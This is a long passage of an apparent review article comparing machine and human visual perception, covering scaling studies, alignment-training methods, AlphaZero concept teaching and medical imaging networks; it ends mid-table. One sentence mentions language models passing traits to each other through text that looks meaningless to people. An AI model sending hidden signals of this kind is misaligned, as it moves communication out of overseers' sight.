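For some years, networks seemed to become more humanlike as they improved. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects respond to pictures similarly to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. A network trained only to name objects matched the neurons' activity better than one trained directly to predict it. Many researchers hoped that building better image classifiers would also produce better models of the brain.

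In 2021 Geirhos and Narayanappa's team found similar progress in behaviour on the benchmark of altered photographs described earlier. Networks had long done much worse than people on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures, but the best were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. In many cases, networks trained on ten to a thousand times more images also had higher error consistency with people. People still agreed with each other much more than with any network, but the team concluded that the gap was narrowing.

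Greater robustness does not always make a network more humanlike. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that handles an image alteration better than people do must rely on features that people ignore or give less weight. If so, greater robustness makes a network more humanlike only until it matches people, and less humanlike after that. But a network could also do better by using the same features more reliably, especially when people see each picture for only a fifth of a second.

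### A turning point at about 70% accuracy

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the gap no longer shrinks as models improve. They compared networks with monkeys or people on three tests. On all three, the networks that matched the monkeys or people best were less accurate than the strongest networks available.

The first test used Brain-Score, the public ranking described earlier, and recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Networks predicted these recordings better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. At that accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond 70%, the predictions got worse as accuracy increased.

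Anyone can enter a network in Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so how the network was trained is often unknown. For the second test, the researchers therefore used hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. The brain data came from monkeys that looked at different points in a natural picture, and it mapped how strongly each part of the picture drove their neurons.

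The researchers also used a fairer measure of accuracy. Standard ImageNet scoring accepts only one label per photograph, even if the photograph shows several objects. The researchers used a version that accepts any object present. Five people had provided a human score for it in a year-long experiment. By this measure, 111 networks (about 30%) were as accurate as people, and four, all from a family called EVA, were more accurate. The networks that best matched the monkeys' neurons were of intermediate accuracy. EVA-02, released in 2023, matched them less well, but still about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

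The third test used the ClickMe maps described earlier to compare the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. People made these maps in an online game by marking parts of pictures to teach a computer "student" to recognise the objects. Different players marked much the same parts, and these parts helped people recognise the object more than parts that merely draw attention.

For each picture, the researchers correlated the human map with one showing how much each pixel affected a network's decision. The closest match came from a network given adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Its maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. The match dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one. Some of them relied on background textures, watermarks or other cues that people gave little importance.

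This third result is the most relevant to whether machines will come to perceive the world differently from people. If the most accurate networks rely increasingly on cues that people ignore, their perception will become less human even though their answers look more human.

### How the researchers located the turning points

For each test, Linsley and colleagues plotted every network as a dot, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and closeness to people or monkeys on the vertical axis. Their trend lines follow the upper edge of the dots rather than the middle, so they trace the networks that matched people or monkeys best for their level of accuracy. The turning point is the network at which the line stops rising and starts to fall. On the second test, it was TResNet, a version of the standard ResNet redesigned to run faster.

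The researchers then split the networks at the turning point and looked for features associated with a better match to the neurons in each group. In the less accurate group, these were higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data. In the more accurate group, no feature of the networks' design or training explained the differences in match, including the number of weights, the number of layers and the variety of the training data.

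This second analysis supports a more cautious conclusion than the trend lines do. It suggests that the old way of improving the match no longer works, but it does not identify anything that makes the match worse. Linsley and colleagues describe the match as levelling off and, in some cases, worsening.

Some researchers suggest that very accurate networks have learned ways of seeing that would be difficult for a brain to use. They don't think this is inevitable, because training a network to use the image regions people mark made it more similar to both people and monkeys.

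### A plateau across eight brain datasets

Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, of EPFL in Lausanne, trained more than 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They varied the networks' size and the number of images they learned from, sometimes using as few as one per category. This made it easier to separate the effects of size and data from those of a network's design.

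*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) then compared these networks with eight sets of brain recordings. Three came from electrodes in monkeys' brains. The other five came from people, and used brain scans, EEG or magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As networks grew and learned from more images, they predicted the recordings better, but the improvement slowed and then levelled off in every dataset, with no general decline. Adding training images helped more than adding weights.

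They described the trend with a curve:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is how well a network predicts the brain recordings, on a scale where 1 is the best score that the noise in the recordings allows. X is the amount of one resource (training images, weights or computation). E is the ceiling that S approaches as X grows. A sets how far below E the curve starts, and α sets how quickly it rises toward E.

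The term 10^λ, called the offset, accounts for networks that learn little from small amounts of data. If the offset is 100,000, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images raises the amount in brackets only from 101,000 to 110,000, so S barely changes. Once a network has learned from many millions of images, the offset makes almost no difference.

Without the offset, the distance to the ceiling is A·X^(−α), so each tenfold increase in X multiplies it by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), that factor is about 0.5, so each tenfold increase roughly halves the remaining distance. For example, if the ceiling is 0.6, a network that scores 0.4 would score about 0.5 with ten times the data, 0.55 with a hundred times, and 0.575 with a thousand times.

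The network in this example would never score above 0.6, however much data it received, although a perfect match would score 1. A plateau means that scaling up in the same way has stopped bringing machines closer to the brain, but a large gap can remain.

In the 2024 study, the fitted ceiling was 0.48 for brain recordings and 1, a perfect match, for behaviour. The behavioural test was whether networks confuse the same objects that primates confuse. Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that scaling up present methods might be enough to reproduce this aspect of behaviour, though not the brain activity behind it.

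Models would approach that perfect match extremely slowly. The fitted α for behaviour was only 0.06, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about 13% of the remaining gap. Halving the gap would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

The ClickMe maps became less humanlike as accuracy rose, but this need not contradict the behavioural trend, because the two measure different things. Two observers might both confuse camels with horses because the animals are alike in many ways, even if one looks at the legs and the other at the head. A network could therefore make more humanlike mistakes while relying on less humanlike features.

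### Why the studies disagree

Both teams found that as models become more accurate, their predictions of brain activity eventually stop improving much, and Gokce and Schrimpf describe earlier work by Linsley's team as consistent with this plateau. The teams disagree about whether the match with brain activity then gets worse.

Both teams used the same set of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, so different brain recordings cannot fully explain why their results disagree. Linsley and colleagues found that the match to these recordings fell once networks passed 70% accuracy. Gokce and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the match to the same brain area among their ImageNet-trained networks. The choice of recordings could still matter for the second test, because none of the eight datasets came from that experiment.

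Gokce and colleagues also checked whether the relationship held among their more accurate networks. For the 142 ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and the average match across all eight datasets was 0.67. This check is limited because the 40% cutoff is well below the supposed turning point. A steep rise in the match between 40% and 70% accuracy could hide a slight decline after that. A separate analysis of networks above 70% would be more informative.

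#### The choice of networks

The teams also studied different networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues point out that most comparisons mix models that differ in goals, design, data and size, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. This is true of Linsley's collections. On Brain-Score, for example, the turning point was a network designed to predict brain activity well. Later networks may match the brain less well simply because their designers were not trying to do this.

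Gokce's networks avoid much of this problem, but none of the 600 learned from more than 1.4 million images. Many of the most accurate networks in Linsley's collection had first learned from far larger sets of images from the internet. If the decline begins only with that kind of training, Gokce's 600 networks would not show it. The team therefore checked its curves against 12 larger models, some trained on about two billion images, and these also followed the plateau. That is useful evidence against a general decline, but 12 models is a small sample compared with the 111 in Linsley's collection that reached human accuracy.

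#### Final training on ImageNet

Every network in Linsley's second test went through a final round of training on ImageNet, called fine-tuning, whatever data it had learned from before. Fine-tuning might have taught the networks shortcuts that raise ImageNet scores but that brains do not use.

An experiment by Gokce and colleagues gives this idea some support. When they trained a small vision transformer on brain recordings and ImageNet together, its average match to the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The two goals therefore seem to conflict slightly, at least at this stage of training. But the match changed too little to show that fine-tuning could cause a large decline. A more direct test would compare the same large network before and after its final training on ImageNet.

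#### The formula that links network and brain

Both teams predicted brain responses with a weighted sum of the network's numbers, known as a readout. Brain-Score's procedure first compresses those numbers into a shorter list. If larger networks spread useful information over more numbers, compression could discard more of it and make those networks look less like brains.

Gokce and colleagues checked whether their own plateau depended on such choices. When they mixed each network's numbers at random into a list of 30,000, the scores barely changed. Measures that need no fitted formula, including the CKA measure described earlier, showed the same general pattern, though less clearly. The plateau is therefore unlikely to come from the readout alone.

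The height of the plateau depends partly on how the readout is fitted to the brain data. A more flexible readout, partly shared between participants, raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.527, about the same gain as replacing the small vision transformer with one that has roughly 14 times as many weights. Fitting the readout to more brain recordings helped even more, and the team projected that with enough recordings, the score would be perfect for four of the human datasets. Part of the distance between the plateau and a perfect score may therefore reflect a shortage of brain data. However, a good fit from a flexible readout is weaker evidence of similarity, as Avitan and Golan's simulations showed.

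#### Best cases and averages

Linsley's trend lines follow the best networks at each level of accuracy, while Gokce's curves describe networks in general, so the two can behave differently. A line along the upper edge must fall once it has passed the best network of all, so a fall is not surprising in itself. The steepness and consistency of the fall are what matter.

The upper edge can also fall because fewer networks have high accuracy. Suppose accuracy has no effect on the match, and 100 networks have low accuracy while ten have high accuracy. The best match among the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best among the ten only about 1.5. The line would slope downwards even though the typical match was the same in both groups. This could have affected the Brain-Score result, but it is a poor explanation for the second test, in which more than a hundred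 networks had reached human accuracy.

There is strong evidence that models' match to brain activity plateaus as they improve, but much weaker evidence that it generally declines. A plateau does not rule out growing divergence, because neural predictivity, which measures how well a model's features predict brain activity, is largely unaffected by features the brain lacks. If Muzellec is right that neural activity predicts the features of higher-capacity networks less well, machines could be adding such features while their scores stay level.

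The plateau doesn't cast doubt on the ClickMe result either, because Gokce's team did not compare which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. But the best-matching network in the ClickMe result was trained adversarially, which tends to make a network's pixel-sensitivity maps smoother and more focused on the object, so its training may partly explain the match. A fairer test of the effect of accuracy would compare weak and strong networks trained in the same way.

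### Image generators and judgements of naturalness

The studies above concern networks that recognise things. Programs that generate pictures have to learn what a whole scene usually looks like, including its shadows and reflections. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026), a study from October, tested whether 25 such programs find the same pictures unnatural as people do. Sixteen of them generate images and nine generate video.

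Most of these generators learn to remove random noise from pictures by estimating what was added. They usually make larger errors on pictures that do not fit what they have learned, so the size of the error can roughly measure how unusual a picture is.

The raw error is misleading, however, because it also depends on how much detail a picture contains. Deleting a shadow made a scene less natural but also simpler, so the generators' errors fell. Fukiage therefore rearranged what was already in each picture. In photographs of faces, he turned the eyes and mouth upside down. In computer-made scenes, he mirrored either the floor, which put shadows or reflections under the wrong objects, or the central object, which lit it from the wrong side.

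People rated every picture from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). For each pair, Fukiage compared two differences:

change for the generator = error on altered picture − error on original

change for people = rating of original − rating of altered picture

If a generator's measure of naturalness matches people's, both numbers should be large for the same pairs. Across the pairs of faces, the correlation reached 0.84 for the best generator, and across the lighting scenes it reached 0.64. The better generators also showed the Thatcher effect, an illusion in which upside-down eyes and mouth look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice when the whole face is upside down.

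The generators ranged from 0.14 billion to 20 billion weights, and larger ones tended to match people better. The correlation between size (on a logarithmic scale) and closeness to people was 0.63 for faces and 0.80 for lighting. Size mattered less for faces than a correlation of 0.63 implies, since Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has fewer than a billion weights, had a correlation of 0.825 with people's judgements of faces, close to the highest of any generator.

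Within the lighting test, larger generators were closer to people on shadows and the direction of light, but not on reflections, where the relationship with size was slightly negative (−0.26). Larger generators were more sensitive to faulty reflections, but not to the same faults as people. People found a reflection very unnatural even if its colour was only slightly wrong, whereas the better generators reacted strongly to large errors in colour but hardly at all to small ones. People's ratings of reflections were highly consistent, so noisy ratings cannot explain the difference.

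This is good evidence that machines do not always perceive less like people as they improve. It is less clear that size is the cause, because the larger generators also differ in design and training, and Fukiage notes that recent training collections may reflect people's preferences about pictures. In a small comparison of 11 image generators, those whose pictures people preferred also tended to match people better on lighting, though this hardly held for faces. Companies that compete to please human viewers may therefore be selecting for humanlike judgements.

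Size made less difference among 12 networks that analyse pictures without generating them. Larger ones were somewhat closer to people on faces but no closer on lighting. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) reports a similar result for the smallest colour differences that networks can detect. The old VGG16 remained competitive with much larger and newer networks, and none came close to human thresholds. The effect of size seems to depend on what a network learns to do and which part of perception researchers measure.

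### From scale to calendar years

These trends show what happens as accuracy, size, data or computation increases, not as time passes, so forecasting from them requires knowing how fast that quantity will grow. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in data halved the distance to the ceiling. A network would go from 0.4 to 0.55 in four years if data grew tenfold every two years, but in twenty years if data grew tenfold every ten. The growth rate depends on budgets, computer chips and what companies choose to build, which the trends don't describe.

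The fall beyond 70% ImageNet accuracy also cannot show what much more capable systems will be like, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a network that classifies ImageNet perfectly could still be far weaker than later machines. Accuracy is not a reliable guide to when a network was released either, because engineers still release small, fast networks that are less accurate than large ones from years before.

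Engineers also change the kind of network they build. Most of the networks in these studies learned from labelled still photographs, whereas many newer systems learn from text, images and video together. Such a change could produce a new curve that levels off at a different point. The networks that learned from several views of a scene, described earlier, reached human accuracy on three-dimensional shape, where standard networks had done much worse. A curve fitted only to standard networks would not have predicted that result.

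### The shortage of evidence on the strongest models

The scaling studies provide little evidence about the most capable systems. The largest network in Gokce's main set had 304 million weights, and the largest of the 12 used as a check had 846 million. The team also tested a two-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures in words. It gave the best predictions on the brain scans and magnetic recordings, but its overall match was close to that of the other models in the comparison. Linsley and colleagues mention GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 2 as examples of systems that behave strangely, but did not include them in their three tests.

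The main obstacle is that outside researchers cannot see these systems' internal activity or weights, which also prevents tests with metamers. They can only show the systems pictures and record the answers. Companies often keep model sizes secret too, so researchers cannot place the systems on a scaling curve.

Athreya and Malladi ran the broadest test of this kind. Their 45 models included 23 commercial ones, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.5 to 5 and Gemini 2.5 to 3.5. The models named silhouettes and picked the odd one out in sets of objects and colours. As a group, the commercial models were closer to people than the image-analysis networks. Ten of the 23 beat the best of those networks on objects, and eight beat the best on colours. This counts against the idea that perception steadily becomes less human as models become more capable.

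The results do not show steady convergence with people either. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of its family, beat the best image-analysis networks on both tasks, so a humanlike score did not require the largest model. Among each company's models, the share of colour choices that matched people's varied by at least 32 percentage points, as much as it did among the image-analysis networks. Across all 45 models, accuracy on silhouettes and error consistency with people had a rank correlation of only 0.38, although accuracy itself affects kappa, which makes that figure harder to interpret.

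The commercial models also cover too short a period to reveal a long trend, and they differ in undisclosed ways. To measure change from year to year, researchers would need to give the same tests to each new generation of models when it is released, and keep the test pictures out of the training data. They would also need a measure that still works once models are more accurate than people, and error consistency does not work well in that case. One option would be to cover parts of a picture and record which ones change the model's answer. This method needs no access to the model's weights and does not depend on the model making mistakes.

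## Experiments that train machines or people to close the gap

Researchers can compare existing networks to see whether more capable ones are less humanlike, but not whether capability is the cause. To test that more directly, they can change a network's training and see whether it becomes more humanlike without getting worse at its task. If it does, the difference came from how the network learned, not its capability. Researchers have also tried teaching people to use a machine's concepts.

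### Retraining networks on human similarity judgements

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several German institutes developed AligNet, a method that changes how networks group objects. According to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, standard networks represent close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as the one between dogs and fish. One network placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds looked similar.

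One way to close the gap is to train networks on people's odd-one-out choices. The THINGS choices cover only 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object, so the researchers used these choices to build a teacher network that could judge any number of other pictures.

They started with SigLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with text. It agreed with 44.2% of the human choices, where guessing would score 33% and the best possible score is about 67%. They then fitted a formula that rescales and mixes the 1,152 numbers in its representation:

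x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the original list of numbers, x′ is the new one, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The researchers adjusted W and b until similarities between the new lists predicted people's choices. A penalty for large rearrangements preserved the fine distinctions SigLIP already made. The researchers also fitted the formula to estimates of how divided people were, so that if 60% of people would pick the candelabra and 40% the table, the teacher would learn that split and not just the more popular answer. The teacher's agreement with people rose to 61.7%. Avitan and Golan's doubts about flexible fitting matter less here, because the researchers were trying to make a network more humanlike, not to find out which networks already were.

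Next, the teacher processed ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and a program sorted them into clusters of similar pictures. The program drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For every set, the teacher gave the probability that each picture was the odd one out.

Finally, the researchers retrained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. For each set of three, the student's error was

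error = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

where the p values are the teacher's probabilities and the q values are the student's. The error is zero if they agree exactly. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student that gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has an error of about 0.18. One that gives 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 has an error of only 0.02. A further penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values, so that it would not forget what it had already learned.

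### What AligNet changed

Seven student networks matched between 34.8% and 51.2% of the human choices in THINGS before retraining, and between 59.4% and 62.5% afterwards. Although they had originally been trained in quite different ways, they ended up matching people almost equally well.

A large part of the students' improvement depended on the human data rather than just on copying a stronger network. When the researchers repeated the procedure using as teacher the original SigLIP, which had not been fitted to human choices, the students reached only 46% to 50%.

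The team also collected judgements from 473 people on new sets of photographs, some requiring broad comparisons and others fine ones.

| Pictures in the set | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The scores are how often a network, or a single person, picked the same picture as the majority of people. A network can score higher than a person because it has learned something like the average opinion, while each person also has quirks. The retrained networks also tended to be unsure about the sets that people took longest to answer. Before retraining, this was clearly true only for sets with two pictures from one category and one from another.

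Retraining reversed the effect of size when the researchers compared three sizes of a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet labels. Before retraining, the largest agreed with 34.8% of people's choices in THINGS, and the smallest with 39.3%. After retraining, the largest was slightly closer to people, at 60.8% against 59.4%.

AligNet also made most networks more accurate on unfamiliar material. When networks had only one labelled example of each category to learn from, AligNet improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. Networks also got better at recognising, say, poodles and German shepherds as dogs after seeing only other breeds. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

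The gains were smaller for networks that were already strong. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic versions of objects. Its successor, SigLIP2, gained little or no accuracy on such images, and sometimes lost some. AligNet barely changed which small distortions of an image patch the networks treated as similar. It seems to have changed how networks group objects much more than what they detect.

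General-purpose systems may close part of this gap without special training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025, matched the majority on 61.3% of the broad comparisons, about as often as one person does. The older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it on 55.0%. Both scored lower than the retrained networks.

### Discouraging cues that people ignore

A network can group objects as people do and still recognise them by different parts of the picture than people use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a training method called the neural harmonizer. Agreement with human importance maps had declined among the most accurate networks, and the method was meant to reverse that decline.

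The method adds a penalty to ordinary training:

total error = labelling error + λ₁ × (difference between maps) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

For each picture, one map comes from a person and the other from the network. The λ values set how much each penalty counts, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

Suppose people's clicks on a photograph give a dog's face a score of 10, its body 4, the grass 1 and the sky 1. The method subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative values to zero, which leaves 1.63 for the face and 0 for everything else. If the network depends mostly on the grass, the same steps might leave 1.73 for the grass and 0 for the rest. The difference between the two maps is then √(1.63² + 1.73²), or about 2.4. If the network comes to depend on the face instead, the difference falls to 0.1. Because of the rescaling, a network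 cannot reduce the penalty for this difference by becoming less sensitive to the whole picture. The method also compares blurred versions of the maps, so a network is penalized less for depending on an area close to where people clicked than on one far away.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way, using human maps from ClickMe for some ImageNet pictures and labels alone for the others. A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people. The best of 84 existing networks had reached 38%. The transformer's accuracy on ImageNet also rose by 4%. Two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, improved on both measures too, while EfficientNetB0's accuracy hardly changed.

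Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy could have come from other details of the training. When the researchers trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 the same way but without the harmonizer, the networks reached only their usual accuracy, but the researchers do not report this check for the transformer. The results still show that these networks could rely on more humanlike cues without losing accuracy.

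A separate experiment makes it less likely that a network learns to produce humanlike maps without changing how it reaches its answers. Researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of a picture's most important pixels and gave 199 people just over half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. With more pixels, the harmonised transformer's accuracy improved in much the same way as people's, although its training had not rewarded this. An ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently.

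The experiment used ImageNet, which suits human cues because people chose its labels and the parts they click on usually belong to the labelled object. It cannot show whether the penalty would be harmless on a task where machines far outperform people by using other evidence. Fel and colleagues also did not try the penalty on the largest models, which they thought might need more human maps.

### Balancing two training goals

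Networks can also become more humanlike without extra human judgements. In the study introduced earlier, Chang Ortega and colleagues varied only what a network was trained to do. A discriminative network learns which label fits an image, while a generative one learns which images are likely to occur.

The researchers used joint energy-based models, in which one network does both jobs:

log P(image and label) = log P(label | image) + log P(image)

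Suppose a network scores a photograph 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and scores a patch of noise 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". The gap between the scores is 4 for both images, so an ordinary classifier gives "cat" a 98% probability each time. The generative part also depends on how high the scores are. It adds e⁵ and e¹ for the photograph, which makes about 151, and e² and e⁻² for the noise, which makes about 7.5. This gives the photograph about 20 times the probability of the noise. Generative training raises this total for real photographs and lowers it for images the network generates.

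A setting called α controls the mix of discriminative and generative training, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). The researchers trained networks at eleven values of α, 0.1 apart, and compared them with people on six tests.

| Test | Human ceiling or reference | Setting closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which distorted patch looks more like the original | 83% agreement | about 0.6 |
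| Judging how glossy a surface looks | correlation of 1 (theoretical maximum) | 0.5 |
| Reproducing how people's answers are divided | mismatch of 0.55 (lower is better) | 0.8 |
| Error consistency on altered photographs | 0.39 | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape bias | about 96% | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Agreement with ClickMe maps | 1 | 0.3 |

An intermediate setting came closest to people every time, but the remaining gap was sometimes large. The best mixed networks had a shape bias of nearly 70%, compared with about 96% for people. Their error consistency with people was also lower than that of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which were trained on much more data.

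The evidence against purely discriminative training is stronger than the evidence against purely generative training. At an α of 1, the network is not trained to label, so its labels are arbitrary and it cannot do well on tests that depend on them, such as shape bias. Among the networks that did learn labels, shape bias kept rising with the generative share. The patch and gloss tests are fairer because they can use the network's internal representation instead of its labels, and mixed networks also did best on those. On gloss, the purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one, but an earlier study of two differently designed networks found the opposite.

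Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that generative training makes networks rely more on shape because a network can identify a cat from its fur, but needs some information about how the parts fit together to judge whether a whole picture is plausible. To test this, they took pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture and altered them step by step to raise the probability the network assigned them. This made networks trained with an α of 0.3 or more classify the pictures by shape more often, but made almost no difference to networks with purely discriminative training.

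Because the networks had the same design, size and data, the training goal must have caused the differences in how humanlike they were. But the best setting ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single balance made a network most humanlike in every respect.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can also try to teach people what a machine has learned, instead of making machines more humanlike. Chess is well suited to this because the best programs are far stronger than any person. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself.

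AlphaZero learned many familiar chess ideas without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the network's internal numbers. This is some of the better evidence that machine and human concepts can converge without human examples, though AlphaZero and people share a board and a set of rules.

Another study suggests that such networks differ from people in their deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. They interpret this drop as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers could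 simply be discarding general descriptions of the board and keeping what matters for the next move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts people might not have. They treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal numbers that distinguishes the moves it chooses from worse alternatives. They kept a concept only if it seemed new to human chess and another network could learn it from examples. The second requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

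Four grandmasters then each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first tried to solve some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that even the best human players can learn from machines in this way.

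The sample is too small to show how much the four grandmasters learned. One extra correct answer out of 16 is a gain of 6 percentage points, and five extra out of 12 is a gain of 42. If a player had an even chance of solving each puzzle, their scores on two sets of 16 would typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone. Luck is less likely to explain why all four improved, since the chance of that would be 1 in 16 if each was equally likely to do better or worse. But no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to an unusual kind of puzzle.

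The study suggests that some concepts are unfamiliar to people only because nobody has shown them the right examples. It is much weaker evidence of how many machine concepts people could learn. The researchers selected the most teachable ones, and even then one grandmaster failed to learn one of them. The rejected candidates were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many may have been accidental patterns that AlphaZero did not use as concepts.

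Chess also tests only one part of perception. A grandmaster and AlphaZero both have complete information about the position, so they can differ in how they group positions but not in what they can detect.

### Whether developers would want humanlike perception

Developers have a reason to use methods like AligNet and the neural harmonizer when they also improve accuracy. But AligNet helped strong networks less than weak ones, so this incentive may fade as ordinary training improves. Training on brain recordings slightly reduced accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to use it.

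Some methods also take more computation to train. Training the harmonised networks took about a day on eight specialised processor cores. Joint energy-based models have to generate and refine images throughout training, and each ImageNet run took up to four or five days on a powerful chip, even for a fairly small network. Chang Ortega and colleagues found the training unstable without careful adjustment. A company would need a good reason to use such methods on a very large model.

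Companies could accept a small loss of accuracy to make a machine perceive more as people do when people will judge or supervise its work. Someone who searches a photo collection for "things to sit on" wants the program to group objects as people do. People who supervise a machine may also find its mistakes easier to anticipate if it relies on the same cues they do. As noted earlier, companies that make image generators may already face pressure to match human perception.

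In other settings, humanlike perception may be a disadvantage. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that it can bring human errors, biases and overconfidence, and the AligNet team says that a perfect match with human judgement may not always be desirable. Fel and colleagues note that networks have outperformed people on some biomedical tasks where biology provides a definite answer. If such a network succeeds by using parts of a scan that doctors ignore, penalising it for doing so could remove its advantage.

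Developers may be able to make a system perceive like people in some ways and differently in others. AligNet made networks group objects more like people do, but left their response to small distortions almost unchanged. A medical system could use faint signs that doctors miss and still report its findings in categories they understand. Its explanations would then seem familiar to doctors even as its perception moved further from theirs.

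## Machines that use signals people cannot perceive

Some medical neural networks already rely on signs that doctors miss in the same images. Other machines use data that human senses can't detect, such as radar echoes. Language models can also pass traits to each other through text that looks meaningless to people. These systems show how machine perception differs from human perception in practice, and how much of it people can recover.

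### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they do not learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on almost 1.8 million of these photographs and found that it could tell the sexes apart. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.97, which means that if it were shown a randomly chosen man's photograph and a randomly chosen woman's, it would give the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

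Networks have done less well in ordinary clinics. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of new photographs from the same study, but in only 78.6% of those from an eye hospital. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 for predicting sex in a mixed group of patients.

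To find out what such networks use, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on about 3,300 retinal photographs. They studied maps of the regions it relied on, and photographs that a program had altered so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. From these they identified 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Men's retinal blood vessels had a greater total length, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in men.

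The researchers then showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they were right 65.9% of the time. Thirty-one people who had never worked with such photographs improved just as much, so the doctors' experience gave them no advantage.

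Choosing between two photographs measures the same thing as AUC, so the doctors' 66% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. Delavari's own network scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so people had learned roughly as much as it had. They remained far below Poplin's 0.97. A rough calculation suggests how much they were missing. If a measurement averages d standard deviations higher in men, picking the photograph with the higher value gives

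AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The strongest of the five differences, the number of branching points, has a d of 0.3 and so gives an AUC of about 0.58. An AUC of 0.97 needs a d of about 2.7. Independent cues combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so it would take about 80 cues as strong as the branching points to reach that. The large network may instead use a few strong cues that nobody has found. Either way, people have probably recovered only a small part of the signal.

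### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. It was as high as 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists do no better than guessing at this task, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

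The researchers checked whether the networks were using something obvious that differs between groups, such as body size or disease.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
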